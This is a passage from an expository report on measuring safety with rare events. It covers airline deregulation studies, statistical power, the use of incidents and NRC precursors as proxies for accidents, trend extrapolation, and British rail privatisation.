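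The result changes again with deaths per boarding, which puts entrants almost level with the trunk airlines. Barnett and Higgins's measure counts a full jumbo jet and a half-empty small jet equally if everyone aboard dies. Counting deaths gives more weight to the larger aircraft, and the trunk airlines' few crashes included the Chicago DC-10, with 259 passengers. A passenger choosing a flight might prefer the measure that averages over flights, while someone counting the nation's losses would want the number of deaths.

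Studies of total accidents, by contrast, mostly found that entrants were no less safe. In Evans's data on 105 airlines over 1971–87, entrants were safer, whether he counted only wholly new airlines or included the former charter and intrastate ones. He suggests that inspectors may have watched newly certified airlines more closely. Kanafani and Keeler put Southwest and Pacific Southwest in different groups. They also counted Braniff and Continental as entrants because both had restarted after bankruptcy, though they allowed for each separately in the regression.

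Adding Oster and Zorn's three accident rates for other jet carriers gives 3.3 per million departures, or about 11 accidents. At the trunk airlines' rate, these carriers would have had about eight. Even at that rate, they would have had 11 or more by chance nearly a fifth of the time, so the count is no evidence that entrants were worse. But with eight expected accidents and a much larger comparison group, the study had 80% power only if entrants' true rate was at least 2.2 times the trunk airlines' rate. It could easily have missed a rate 50% higher.

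The findings on total and fatal accidents are therefore less contradictory than they look. Entrants could have had somewhat more accidents of every kind, or about the same number but with a larger share of them fatal. Rose leans towards the second explanation, because in her data an airline's experience was strongly related to its fatal accidents but had little relation to its total accidents. She also cites Oster and Zorn's finding that entrants had 0.60 pilot-error accidents per million departures, against 0.16 for trunk airlines, which might mean that entrants' crews were less experienced or less well trained. However, the entrants' rate is based on two accidents in 3.3 million departures.

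Later entrants supplied more data. For 1991–95, Savage found 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures on new jet airlines and 5.05 on established ones, a statistically significant difference. The new airlines had about 55 events, where the established rate would have produced 37. By the formula, 37 expected events are just enough to detect a 50% rise. These counts are larger than the earlier ones mostly because they include incidents, which are a different outcome from crashes. The groups had also changed. Savage counted Southwest as established, along with Midwest Express, which had accounted for half of the death risk in Higgins's calculation.

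### Why airline safety rankings reshuffle

Comparisons between individual airlines rely on even fewer accidents. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* adapts rankings from Barnett's work that compare eight major US airlines by death risk over three overlapping decades. Among airlines with no passenger deaths, the order depends on the number of flights.

| Airline | 1974–83 | 1979–88 | 1984–93 |
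|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 1* |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1* | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2* | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4* | 2* | 2* |
| F | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 6 | 1* | 6 |
| H | 3* | 8 | 8 |

A different airline ranks first in each decade, and each of these airlines ranks in the bottom half in the other two, even though neighbouring decades share five years of data. Airline H had no deaths in the first decade and ranked last in the next two.

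Equally safe airlines would produce much the same table. Suppose eight airlines each make 400,000 flights a year and have the same rate of 0.22 fatal accidents per million flights. Each would average 0.88 fatal accidents a decade. The Poisson formula gives each airline a 41% chance of having none, a 37% chance of one and a 22% chance of two or more. On average, about three of the eight would have none, three would have one and two would have two or more. In the real table, between two and four airlines have none.

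The FAA study compares judging airlines to testing a die. An airline that has four of a group's six crashes may be no more dangerous than the others, just as a fair die rolled six times will sometimes show one number at least four times. The study puts the chance of that happening with the die at around 10%, but the exact figure is 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

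Even when airlines are pooled, one crash can reverse the apparent trend in safety. Higgins found that, over 13 million flights by the large international airlines, passengers' risk nearly doubled, from one in 4.1 million flights in 1976–80 to one in 2.2 million in 1981–86. If one crash with no survivors had happened in the earlier period instead of the later one, the risk would have fallen from one in 2.4 million to one in 3.2 million.

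Some differences are large enough to detect even with few accidents. Barnett and Higgins report that the flag carriers of Communist and developing countries had eight times the death risk of those from industrialised countries, and that this gap had lasted about 25 years. By the formula, detecting a ratio of eight requires only one or two baseline accidents, and a gap found repeatedly over decades is much harder to attribute to luck than one found once. Nobody has shown that market structure has an effect that large.

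### Why significant results from weak studies are too large

When a study has low power, its statistically significant results exaggerate the effect. A small sample reaches significance only if the count is extreme, so the significant estimates are the ones most inflated by chance. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error, and an estimate in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error.

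Suppose price competition raises the accident rate by 50%, and a researcher compares two equal groups of airlines. If the safer group has five accidents, the other needs 15 before an exact test finds a significant difference. With 15, the researcher would report that competition triples the accident rate. If five accidents are expected in the baseline group, the researcher would detect the true 50% rise only about one time in nine.

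Estimates of smaller effects can even have the wrong sign. If the true rise is 20%, the same study would find a statistically significant difference about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect. In roughly a fifth of those results, the competitive group would appear safer.

The new-entrant comparison has the same weakness. At the established rate, the expected number of fatal accidents among entrants was 0.27, and a two-sided 5% test needs at least three to find a significant difference. Three accidents would be 11 times the established rate. If entrants had really been three times as dangerous, their expected number would have been 0.8, and the chance of three or more would have been about 5%. Any significant result would then have given a ratio of at least 11, nearly four times the true one.

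A true ratio of 11 would also produce three accidents quite often, so this doesn't prove that entrants were only three times as dangerous. Judging between the two ratios requires evidence beyond the three crashes about the likely size of the effect. Savage's 50% figure for the next generation of entrants makes a ratio of two or three easier to believe than 11, though it covers different airlines and mostly minor events.

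## Using incidents and near misses in place of accidents

When accidents are too few to compare, researchers often count a more frequent event, known as a proxy. For air crashes, the usual proxy is the incident. Per million departures in 1981–86, the large US airlines in Rose's 1990 study had 87 reported incidents and about three accidents. Detecting a 20% rise takes about 430 events. US airlines have that many accidents in 18 years, but at Rose's rate they would report that many incidents in about seven months.

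Incidents accumulate faster than accidents, but counting them is only useful if a change in reported incidents means a similar change in accidents. That depends on the probability that an incident is reported and the probability that it leads to an accident, and competition could plausibly alter either.

### From reported incidents to accidents

Let N be the number of incidents that really happen, including those that go on to become accidents. Let *r* be the chance that someone reports an incident, and *e* the chance that an incident escalates into an accident. Then

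reported incidents = N × r

accidents = N × e

Dividing one by the other removes N, which nobody observes:

accidents = reported incidents × e / r

Reported incidents therefore give the right comparison between two market structures only if *e* and *r* are the same under both, or happen to change by the same factor.

Suppose an industry has 10,000 incidents a year and reports them all, and one in 1,000 becomes an accident, so there are ten accidents a year. After deregulation there are 8,000 incidents a year, but one in 500 becomes an accident, so there are 16 accidents. Incidents have fallen by 20%, which looks like an improvement, but accidents have risen by 60%.

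The share of mistakes that become crashes could change if firms cut back on whatever prevents that escalation, such as experienced crews. The share of accidents that are fatal does differ between types of airline. In Savage's figures for 1992–96, 24% of commuter airlines' accidents were fatal, compared with 11% of large airlines'. Using all accidents as a proxy for fatal ones would therefore have put the commuter airlines' relative risk at about half its true level.

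Changes in reporting can mislead in the same way. If the true number of incidents stays constant and the share reported falls from 80% to 60%, the reported count falls by a quarter. A low reporting rate does no harm by itself, because an airline that has always reported half its incidents can still be compared with itself over time, as long as that share doesn't change when its market does.

### Rose's accident results

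Rose ran nearly the same model on accidents and on incidents, so her 1990 study is useful for seeing the benefits and drawbacks of using incidents as a proxy. Her accident data cover 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, or 726 airline-years. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, 0.165 of them fatal, for a total of about 980 accidents, of which about 120 were fatal.

She assumed that accidents follow a Poisson distribution whose average depends on the airline's departures and its circumstances:

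expected accidents = departures × exp(b₀ + b₁ × last year's operating margin + other terms)

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating expenses. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident lowers the current year's profit through repairs, damages and lost passengers, and she wanted to measure the effect of profit on accidents. The exponential function keeps the predicted rate above zero and makes the coefficients easy to interpret. For example, if b₁ is −1, one extra percentage point of margin lowers the accident rate by about 1%.

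The other terms are average flight length, the miles the airline had flown since 1954, the share of its flights that were international, and whether it was based in Alaska. Airlines based there had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere. A separate term for each year accounts for changes that affected all airlines at once, such as better radar.

Rose estimated b₁ at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. An airline whose margin was 7.6 points higher, one standard deviation in her data, would have 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95% interval for that change runs from 14% fewer to 0.6% more, so the estimate is not quite significant at the 5% level.

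The estimated effect became larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with its own long-run average. This is evidence against the idea that some managers are just good at both making money and avoiding crashes, because the comparison removes most lasting differences between airlines.

In her 1991 survey, Rose estimates that a five-point rise in margin reduces fatal accidents by more than 15% and accidents of all kinds by 5%. Her estimate for fatal accidents is distinguishable from zero in the full sample, but it is based on about 120 events and becomes very imprecise when she divides the airlines by size. For the largest airlines, the 95% interval for a 7.6-point rise in margin runs from 53% fewer fatal accidents to 39% more.

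Rose relied mainly on total accidents because she thought it likely that the same process generates fatal and nonfatal ones. Her estimates leave some room to doubt this assumption about how accidents escalate. If a five-point rise in margin cuts all accidents by 5% and fatal ones by 15%, then the share of accidents that are fatal also falls by about a tenth. But the estimates are imprecise enough that the two percentage reductions could be equal.

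### Rose's incident results

When Rose split her accident data into the ten years before and the ten years after deregulation, the standard errors doubled and neither period gave a conclusive result. She then used incidents for a more precise test. Her incident data covered 26 of the airlines for 1981–86 and came from an FAA database that combines the airlines' own reports with events the FAA recorded itself, such as near collisions.

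The table shows the estimated change in each rate for one extra percentage point of operating margin, with standard errors in brackets. Both columns compare each airline with itself over time and allow for year-to-year changes common to all airlines.

| Airline size | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000 departures a year) | −2.8% (0.9) | −4.2% (0.5) |
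| Medium | −1.8% (0.6) | −2.7% (0.2) |
| Large (over 225,000 departures a year) | −0.7% (0.6) | +0.7% (0.1) |

The incident estimates are far more precise than the accident estimates, and the two agree for small and medium airlines. For large airlines, the sign reverses, and the estimate of +0.7% is about five standard errors from zero. Taken literally, this means that airlines such as American and United become more dangerous when they are more profitable. It could also mean that large airlines report incidents more carefully in good years. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

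Reporting can badly distort incident counts, as international flights show. In the accident data, they were 35% more dangerous than domestic flights. In the incident data, they had between 1% and 5% of the incidents expected on domestic flights. If accidents are the better guide, the incident count understates the relative danger of international flights by a factor of 27 to 135. Rose thinks reporting is at least part of the reason, since the FAA knows less about what happens outside US airspace and can't easily detect when an airline doesn't report an incident.

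Reporting also changes over time. In the mid-1980s, air traffic control adopted software that automatically reported aircraft flying too close together, and the number of reported near collisions rose whether or not flying had become more dangerous. Rose's yearly terms remove an increase that affected every airline equally, but they would not remove a larger increase at airlines that fly mostly from crowded airports.

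Rose gives further reasons for preferring accidents in her 1987 paper. What counts as an incident is partly a matter of judgement, and campaigns to improve reporting can raise the number by themselves. The definition used by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, leaves room for judgement because it covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation", as Georgetown University quotes it. Incidents are also more likely than accidents to result from controllers' errors. This is a serious problem for a study of the 1980s, because the government dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981, three years after deregulation.

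Safety citations are no easier to interpret. Rose points out that record fines in the 1980s might have meant that airlines had become careless, or that the FAA wanted to look serious about enforcement. Measures of what an airline puts into safety can also mislead, because an airline may put in less without becoming less safe. The economist Kennet, whose work Rose described in 1991, studied the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. The time between workshop visits had grown since deregulation, but the probability of an engine shutdown had not changed. Airlines may just have stopped doing maintenance they didn't need.

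### Which way the reporting bias runs

A biased proxy can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. Rose argues that airlines in financial trouble probably report a smaller share of their incidents. This would tend to lower their reported counts, and so weaken the relationship she finds between lower profits and more incidents at small and medium airlines.

Suppose a small airline's margin falls and its true number of incidents rises by 30%, but the share it reports drops from 80% to 70%. Its reported incidents rise by only 14%. A researcher who finds an increase despite this drop in reporting has, if anything, underestimated the true increase.

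The same argument weakens the result for large airlines. Even if their true incident rate didn't depend on profit, a drop in reporting from 80% to 77% when margins fell by five points would produce the positive coefficient in the table. Rose's assumption is convenient, since it supports her main finding and also explains the result that conflicts with it, but it is quite possibly right.

This argument assumes that struggling airlines report less. But inspectors may watch them more closely, as Evans suggested they did with new airlines, and then more of their incidents would reach the FAA's database. The bias would reverse, making low profits look more dangerous than they are. Kanafani and Keeler's finding that new airlines reported fewer near collisions is ambiguous for the same reason, as Rose notes.

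### Heinrich's ratio and the dispute over it

People who use incidents as a proxy often assume that *e* is fixed, so that serious accidents are always the same fraction of minor events. The best-known version of this assumption comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In 1931 he estimated that of every 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that a company could prevent major injuries by reducing the number of accidents that cause no injury.

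Critics object that minor and severe events often have different causes. A company can eliminate most slips and falls without making an explosion any less likely. Heinrich's figure is also an average, which can be accurate in a given year but useless for predicting what happens when the mix of events changes.

Suppose an airline industry has 1,000 bumps on the ground a year, of which one in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe, and 50 badly flown approaches, of which one in 100 does. Expected catastrophes are 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 a year. Now suppose competition makes ground crews more efficient, so bumps fall to 700, while less experienced pilots raise the number of bad approaches to 60. Total incidents fall by 28%, but expected catastrophes rise by 19%, to 0.607 a year. Neither kind of incident has become more likely to escalate. Catastrophes per incident rose because bad approaches became a larger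 share of the total.

A change of this size seems to have happened in US aviation. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) reports that from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the big US domestic airlines' rate of reported events, minor and serious together, doubled, while a passenger's risk of death fell to a third. The ratio of death risk to the event rate therefore fell about sixfold. Deregulation came in the middle of that period, so a researcher who compared the rates of reported events before and after it would have concluded that flying had become twice as dangerous.

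Barnett and Wang also tested the proxy across major US airlines for January 1990 to March 1996. They calculated correlations between the airlines' rates of nonfatal events and their passengers' risk of death. The correlations should be positive if nonfatal events predict deaths.

| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
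| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four are negative, and they are more negative for more serious events. Barnett and Wang conclude that nonfatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety, although they are worth investigating individually.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With ten airlines, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.63 to be statistically significant. The death risks are also mostly noise. USAir's was about a fifth of that of the other long-established national airlines in one decade and five times theirs in the next, 1987–96. Barnett and Wang calculate that equally safe airlines would produce a share of deaths as lopsided as USAir's in 1987–96 about 11% of the time. If the airlines were equally safe, even a perfect proxy would show no correlation with their death records. The sixfold change over time is harder to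 dismiss, though better reporting and better aircraft could each account for part of it.

### Weighting events by how close they came

An analyst can estimate *e* for each event instead of assuming that every event is equally likely to escalate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for US reactors since 1979. A precursor is its term for an event that moves a reactor measurably closer to core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, staff start with the event reports that plant owners must file, discard those that clearly matter little, and run the rest through a computer model of the plant.

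Some events are disturbances, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the electricity grid. For these the analyst asks how likely core damage was, given the disturbance and whatever else was broken at the time. The logic is easy to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose a plant without grid power has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and a further backup with a 1 in 25 chance. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in 62,500 times. If one generator was already out for repair, the chance is 1 in 1,250. The same storm then gets 50 times the weight. (Real models have to cover many more sequences, including failures with a common cause.)

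Other events are hidden weaknesses, such as a generator that would not have started if needed. The analyst weights such an event by multiplying the extra risk by how long it lasted. If the fault raised the chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 per year to 5 in 100,000 per year and went unnoticed for three months, the event's weight is 4 in 100,000 times a quarter of a year, or 1 in 100,000.

The NRC counts a hidden weakness as a precursor if its weight is at least one in a million. It calls precursors of at least one in 10,000 important and those of at least one in 1,000 significant. Significant precursors are very rare. According to an older NRC annual report, the last one was identified in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

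Hunter (2025) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that plant owners filed 165 event reports in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and found nine precursors. They added a tenth, with a provisional rating, from an inspection at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where the owner had not reported it.

The threshold for disturbances can be higher than one in a million and varies from plant to plant. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 had a weight of 6 in a million but didn't count as a precursor, because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at the South Texas plant in July had a weight of 4 in a million and did count. Anyone comparing owners by their number of precursors would need to allow for these differences or apply one threshold to every plant.

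Precursors solve much of the small-numbers problem. Hunter counts 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. If two equal groups of reactors had 37 each, the formula from the previous section implies that a study could detect a rise as small as about 75% in one of them. For core-damage accidents, a study of 50 reactors over 20 years could detect only a rise of about 80-fold or more. This makes precursors attractive for studying the reactor sales, although economists have also used several other proxies for this.

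Adding up the weights measures risk better than counting the events, but most of the precision is lost. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk. Summing the squares of all 74 shares, as in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and taking the inverse shows that the risk is as concentrated as it would be with fewer than five equal-sized events. A comparison between companies could therefore depend on whose plant a storm happened to hit.

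Testing whether the weights are right is harder still. If they are, their sum over many years should match the number of core-damage accidents. Suppose the weights for a decade add up to 0.002 expected accidents and none happens. By the rule of three, zero accidents is compatible with an expected number of up to 3, so the accident record would not reveal an estimate that was 1,500 times too low. Analysts can check individual steps much better. For example, generators start often enough in tests to show how frequently they fail.

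For a study of market structure, the weak point is how the weights account for people's responses once something has gone wrong. If a new owner cut training and its operators became slower in an emergency, the true chance of escalation would rise, but the weights would rise only if an analyst had put slower operators into the model. A change in inspection practice could also change the total, because about half of the 74 precursors came from inspectors' findings rather than the programme's own analyses, compared with 69% for the ten years to 2016.

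### Learning from near misses

Incidents can be signs of danger, but airlines can also learn from them. If airlines investigate their incidents and fix the causes, an airline with many reports could become safer than one with few. This might contribute to the negative correlations that Barnett and Wang found, although those are too weak to need much explanation.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested whether US airlines learn from near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007 and Poisson regressions that compare each airline with itself over time. They describe a near miss as an event that turned out well because of luck rather than good procedures. They found that airlines improved after accidents, their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no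 clear warning of serious danger.

Madsen says in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world, but that "near misses that are considered benign might be slipping through the cracks". He thinks airlines concentrate on the risks that have caused accidents before and may overlook those that could cause the next one.

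This selective learning complicates the use of incidents as a proxy for accidents. Airlines correct the kinds of incident that look alarming and leave the others alone, so the mix of incidents changes over the years, and *e* changes with it. The remaining incidents may become safer or more dangerous on average, depending on whether the ones that look harmless are in fact harmless.

Market structure could also affect safety through learning. At 87 reported incidents per million departures, an airline with 200,000 departures a year would have about 17 incidents to learn from, and one with 2 million would have 174. Each firm in a concentrated industry would therefore have more experience of its own. This advantage shrinks if firms also learn from each other's incidents, as Madsen and his colleagues found they do from accidents. That requires firms to share reports with competitors, and a firm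 that fears bad publicity may prefer not to.

### Checks before relying on a proxy

Someone planning a study can test a proxy in several ways before trusting it.

1. Calculate how large a change in reporting or escalation would overturn the result. If reported incidents fall by 20%, accidents have risen if *e*/*r* has gone up by more than 25%. A drop in reporting from 80% to 64% is enough to do that, so the researcher needs a reason to think it didn't happen.

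2. Find out who files the reports, and date every change in the rules or technology for reporting. Where the data allow it, count self-reported events separately from those that controllers, inspectors or automatic systems record. If competition led airlines to hide incidents, the first count would fall relative to the second. Where reporting systems are new, as they are for AI incidents, an early rise may only mean that more people have begun to use them.

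3. Try the proxy on a difference that is already well established. Airlines from developing countries have had a much higher death risk than those from rich countries for decades. If incident reports made them look safer, as Rose's made foreign flights look safer, the reports would be measuring disclosure.

4. Leave out events that the firms don't control. An airline's competitors have little to do with a controller's mistake, and including such events makes a real effect harder to see. If controllers' errors change in the same years as the market, they can also create a false one.

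5. Repeat the analysis at each level of severity. If competition has a similar estimated effect on minor incidents, serious incidents and accidents, it is more reasonable to expect the same for catastrophes. If the effect grows or changes sign along the way, as it did for Rose's large airlines, extending it to the tail is a guess.

6. Use whatever accidents there are to check that *e* has stayed the same. Detecting the 25% change in the first check would take about 280 accidents in each period, or roughly 12 years of all US airline accidents. For core damage no such count will ever exist, so the case for constant escalation has to come from engineering: tests of backup equipment, emergency drills, and studies of how one failure leads to another.

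## Removing the effect of improving technology

Even an accurate accident count doesn't show how competition affected safety if accidents were already becoming rarer. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991) reports that the major US airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 a year from 1978 to 1990, although they flew far more in the later period. Airlines had spent much of the earlier period replacing propeller aircraft with jets, and accidents were falling well before 1978, so we can't attribute the whole drop to deregulation.

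A before-and-after comparison can make a harmful change look beneficial. Suppose an industry starts with 20 accidents per million departures and technology cuts the rate by 7% a year. Over the first 20 years the rate averages 10.9. Then the market opens, and competition makes every flight 50% more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, while technology keeps improving at the same pace. Over the next 20 years the rate averages 3.8. That is a 65% fall, but without competition the average would have been 2.6.

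Researchers therefore compare the later record with a counterfactual trend, the path the accident rate would have followed had market structure not changed. Nobody can observe that path. OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) quotes Elvik, who reviewed 25 studies of transport deregulation. Most of the studies assume that the earlier trend would have continued. Elvik thinks this is perhaps the most reasonable assumption, provided the researcher has described that trend adequately. It is still a strong assumption, because it requires new improvements to arrive as fast as the old ones did.

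### Fitting a trend to airline accidents

In her 1987 paper, Rose fitted this equation to the accident record of the large US airlines from 1955 to 1986:

ln(accident rate) = b₀ + b₁ × year + b₂ × D

D is 0 before 1978 and 1 from then on. Taking the logarithm turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line, so b₁ measures the yearly rate of improvement. b₂ measures how far the line moved up or down when deregulation began. If b₂ were 0.1, accidents from 1978 on would be about 11% above the trend.

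Accidents per departure fell by 6.4% a year, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Rose credits mainly technology, such as radar, jet engines, stronger materials, better landing aids and more realistic flight simulators. After 1978 the rate was below its trend, but the difference was not statistically significant. The total number of accidents was significantly below its own trend, by about 30%, but this is weaker evidence about safety because the total also depends on how fast traffic grew.

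She also fitted the line to the regulated years alone, 1955–77, and extended it forward. Accident rates up to 1986 were close to the line or slightly below it. When Rose updated the comparison in 1991, the later rates still followed the line closely, but those for 1987–90 were slightly above it. She thought four years were too few to tell a real rise from chance. She also doubted that a rise appearing ten years after deregulation should be attributed to it.

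Kanafani and Keeler ran a similar regression on passenger deaths per passenger-mile and found no change in the trend either. Savage repeated both studies with data up to 1996 and again found no break.

### The gap that appeared when Savage extended the trend

Savage then tried the other method, fitting a trend to 1960–78 only and extending it to 1996. Deaths per passenger-mile followed the extended trend until the string of crashes in the mid-1990s. Accidents per departure levelled off after 1978 and ended far above the trend.

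Part of the difference between the two measures does not reflect how safely airlines flew. The average journey grew from 825 to 990 miles after 1978, spreading the risk of take-off and landing over more miles, which alone would cut deaths per mile by about 17%. Crashes also became more survivable. The average accident killed 80% of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40% by the 1990s.

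Savage also calculated the average yearly change in each decade, using five-year averages to smooth out unusual years:

| Measure | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s (to 1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per departure | −0.4% | −5.6% | −8.2% | −2.1% | +0.8% |
| Fatal accidents per departure | −2.2% | −3.9% | −7.9% | +0.6% | −13.4% |
| Deaths per passenger-mile | −3.7% | −14.1% | −7.4% | −16.4% | +32.8% |

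Five crashes in 1994–96 distort the last two figures for deaths per passenger-mile, so they are best combined. Over the 1980s and 1990s together, the rate fell by 4.3% a year. The figures for all accidents are steadier. Compounding them shows that accidents per departure fell by about 76% over the 1960s and 1970s, but by only 19% in the 1980s.

The same record shows no break in a regression but a large gap in an extrapolation, likely in part because a regression on all the years uses the later ones to fit the trend. If progress slows, the fitted line becomes less steep and the later years lie closer to it. An extrapolation fits the line to the earlier years alone. A finding of "no break" is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, and a large gap may only mean that the early trend was too steep to last.

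### How much the assumed trend matters

If the accident rate had kept falling by 7% a year from 1978 to 1996, it would have ended at 0.93^18, or 27%, of its starting level. An industry whose rate stayed flat would have had nearly four times the predicted number of accidents in 1996. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed trends.

| Assumed yearly fall | Predicted rate after 18 years, as a share of the starting rate | Excess if the actual rate stayed flat |
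|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58% | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 7% | 27% | 3.7 times |
| 9% | 18% | 5.5 times |

The airlines' record is the same in every row. US airlines have enough accidents in total that a 50% rise could be detected in about three years, so chance is a minor problem. The choice of trend matters much more, and more data from after 1978 can't show which trend is right.

Even a researcher who is sure the trend would have continued has to estimate its slope. Rose's standard error implies a yearly fall of between 5.2% and 7.6%. After 18 years, the predicted rate would therefore be between about a quarter and two-fifths of the starting rate.

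The starting year of the trend line also affects the comparison. Rose's line begins in 1955 and Savage's in 1960. Accidents per departure barely fell in the 1950s, so a line that includes the last years of that decade should be less steep, which will make the later record look better. This may be part of why Rose's comparison looks more favourable than Savage's, though hers also stops six years earlier.

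McKenzie's chart of near mid-air collisions is a clearer case. He fitted a line to the reports for 1972–77, extended it to 1990, and found that the 456 reports in 1990 were 45% below the line. But he also mentions that people who reported near misses between 1968 and 1971 had immunity from penalties. When the immunity ended, reports dropped from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972. His line therefore starts when reporting was unusually low, which probably made it too steep and its prediction for 1990, about 830 reports, too high.

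### Savage's case that technology stalled for other reasons

Savage doubts that competition ended three decades of progress, though a critic of deregulation could argue this from the flat accident rate. The big gains of the 1960s and 1970s came from jets and better air traffic control, and an airline can replace its propeller aircraft with jets only once. In 1996 the Boeing 727 and DC-9 were still the main aircraft in the domestic fleet, and controllers were using much the same technology as in 1980.

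He gives several reasons to expect the same under regulation. These second-generation jets were so successful that airlines would probably have kept them even if they could have afforded to replace them. Fuel became cheaper after 1980, which made less fuel-efficient aircraft worth keeping in any kind of market. Specialists still disagreed about whether the newer fly-by-wire jets, which pass the pilot's commands through computers, were safer. Air traffic control was the government's responsibility, and traffic growth after deregulation should have brought in more money to modernise it.

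The argument about air traffic control is the most convincing, because airlines didn't run the system. The argument about aircraft is less certain. Regulated airlines had tended to replace their aircraft early, and it is hard to know how long they would have kept doing so. Savage says it is speculative to claim that deregulation held technology back, but his claim that it didn't is also a judgement about what would have happened if regulation had continued.

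The effect could also have come late. Oster describes an argument from a 1987 conference that regulated airlines had built up a "margin of safety" by exceeding the legal requirements, and were now using it up. Well-trained pilots and carefully maintained aircraft last for years, so accidents would rise only after the margin was gone. If so, there would be no jump in 1978, and the slight rise above Rose's line in 1987–90 might be the start of the harm. A presidential commission reported in April 1988 that it had found nothing to support the idea. In 2012, Oster found that every type of accident had declined, which he attributed mainly to better equipment and pilot training. That makes a large delayed effect unlikely, though new technology could have hidden a small one.

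### Accidents by cause

One way to rely less on a trend is to compare accidents that competition could plausibly affect with accidents that it probably could not. Oster and Zorn did this for the established US airlines. They used official summaries to classify each accident by the event that began it, so an engine failure that the crew then handled badly would count as equipment failure. They treated equipment failure, pilot error, controllers' errors and the actions of other aircraft as causes that deregulation might have made more common, and causes such as weather and unfastened seatbelts as ones it probably would not affect.

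Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents per million departures fell by 54% overall. Rose reports that accidents from each of the four sensitive causes fell by at least that much, and those begun by equipment failure fell by 71%. Equipment failure's share of accidents therefore fell by more than a third, to 0.29/0.46 ≈ 63% of its earlier level. If airlines had been skimping on maintenance, that share should have risen.

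This comparison removes any improvement that affected all causes equally, without requiring an estimate of the trend. But technology doesn't affect all causes equally. Better engines prevent engine failures but do little about turbulence. Suppose better engineering alone would have cut equipment failures by 80%, to 20% of their old rate, and poorer maintenance then made them 45% more common. The result would be 29% of the old rate, which is the 71% fall that Oster and Zorn found. Their evidence counts against a large decline in maintenance, but it can't exclude a moderate one. It also covers only the established airlines, so it has no bearing on the dispute about new ones.

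### Engine histories

Kennet's study of 42 jet engines looks at maintenance directly. Its main results were longer gaps between workshop visits and no change in shutdowns, but these do not show whether deregulation or better knowledge of the engines caused the longer gaps. *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) allowed for other factors that affect the time between overhauls and still found deregulation to be significant.

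A second paper, *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance (replication data)* (Kennet, 1994), models an airline that either keeps running an engine and risks a failure or pays to overhaul it, depending on which has the lower expected cost. The model fits the engines' histories after deregulation but not before. This suggests that airlines began to decide on overhauls by cost once they had to compete on fares, which is hard to explain by technology alone. The change is also consistent with Kahn's suspicion that regulated airlines had been spending too much on quality.

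The evidence that this did no harm is weaker. With only 42 engines, a modest rise in shutdowns would be easy to miss. And an airliner can normally land safely after one engine shuts down, so the study provides little evidence about crashes.

### British railways before and after privatisation

Andrew Evans, a transport risk specialist at Imperial College London (not the Evans who studied new airlines), used the trend method to study British rail privatisation. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) covers almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents. British Rail had been reducing every main type of accident for 27 years, and Evans tested whether the private companies did better or worse than if that trend had continued.

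Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, sets out the trend model:

λ = α × k × exp(β × t)

Here λ is the expected number of accidents in year *t*, k is the number of train-kilometres run that year, α sets the overall level, and β is the yearly trend. He assumed that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which allows for years with no accidents. Rose's logarithm is undefined when the count is zero, so she had to add a special term for 1980, when the large US airlines had no fatal accident.

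Evans estimated α and β from the British Rail years only. He then put the train-kilometres of the privatised years into the formula and added up the accidents it predicted. The OECD report, which he also wrote, gives the results:

| | Fatal accidents to individuals (such as a person struck by a train) | Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | Serious train accidents, mostly non-fatal |
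|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly trend under British Rail | −3.6% | −5.0% | −1.5% | −4.3% |
| Accidents under British Rail | 1,748 | 71 | 141 | 5,279 |
| Expected after privatisation | 319 | 10.8 | 43.5 | 1,146 |
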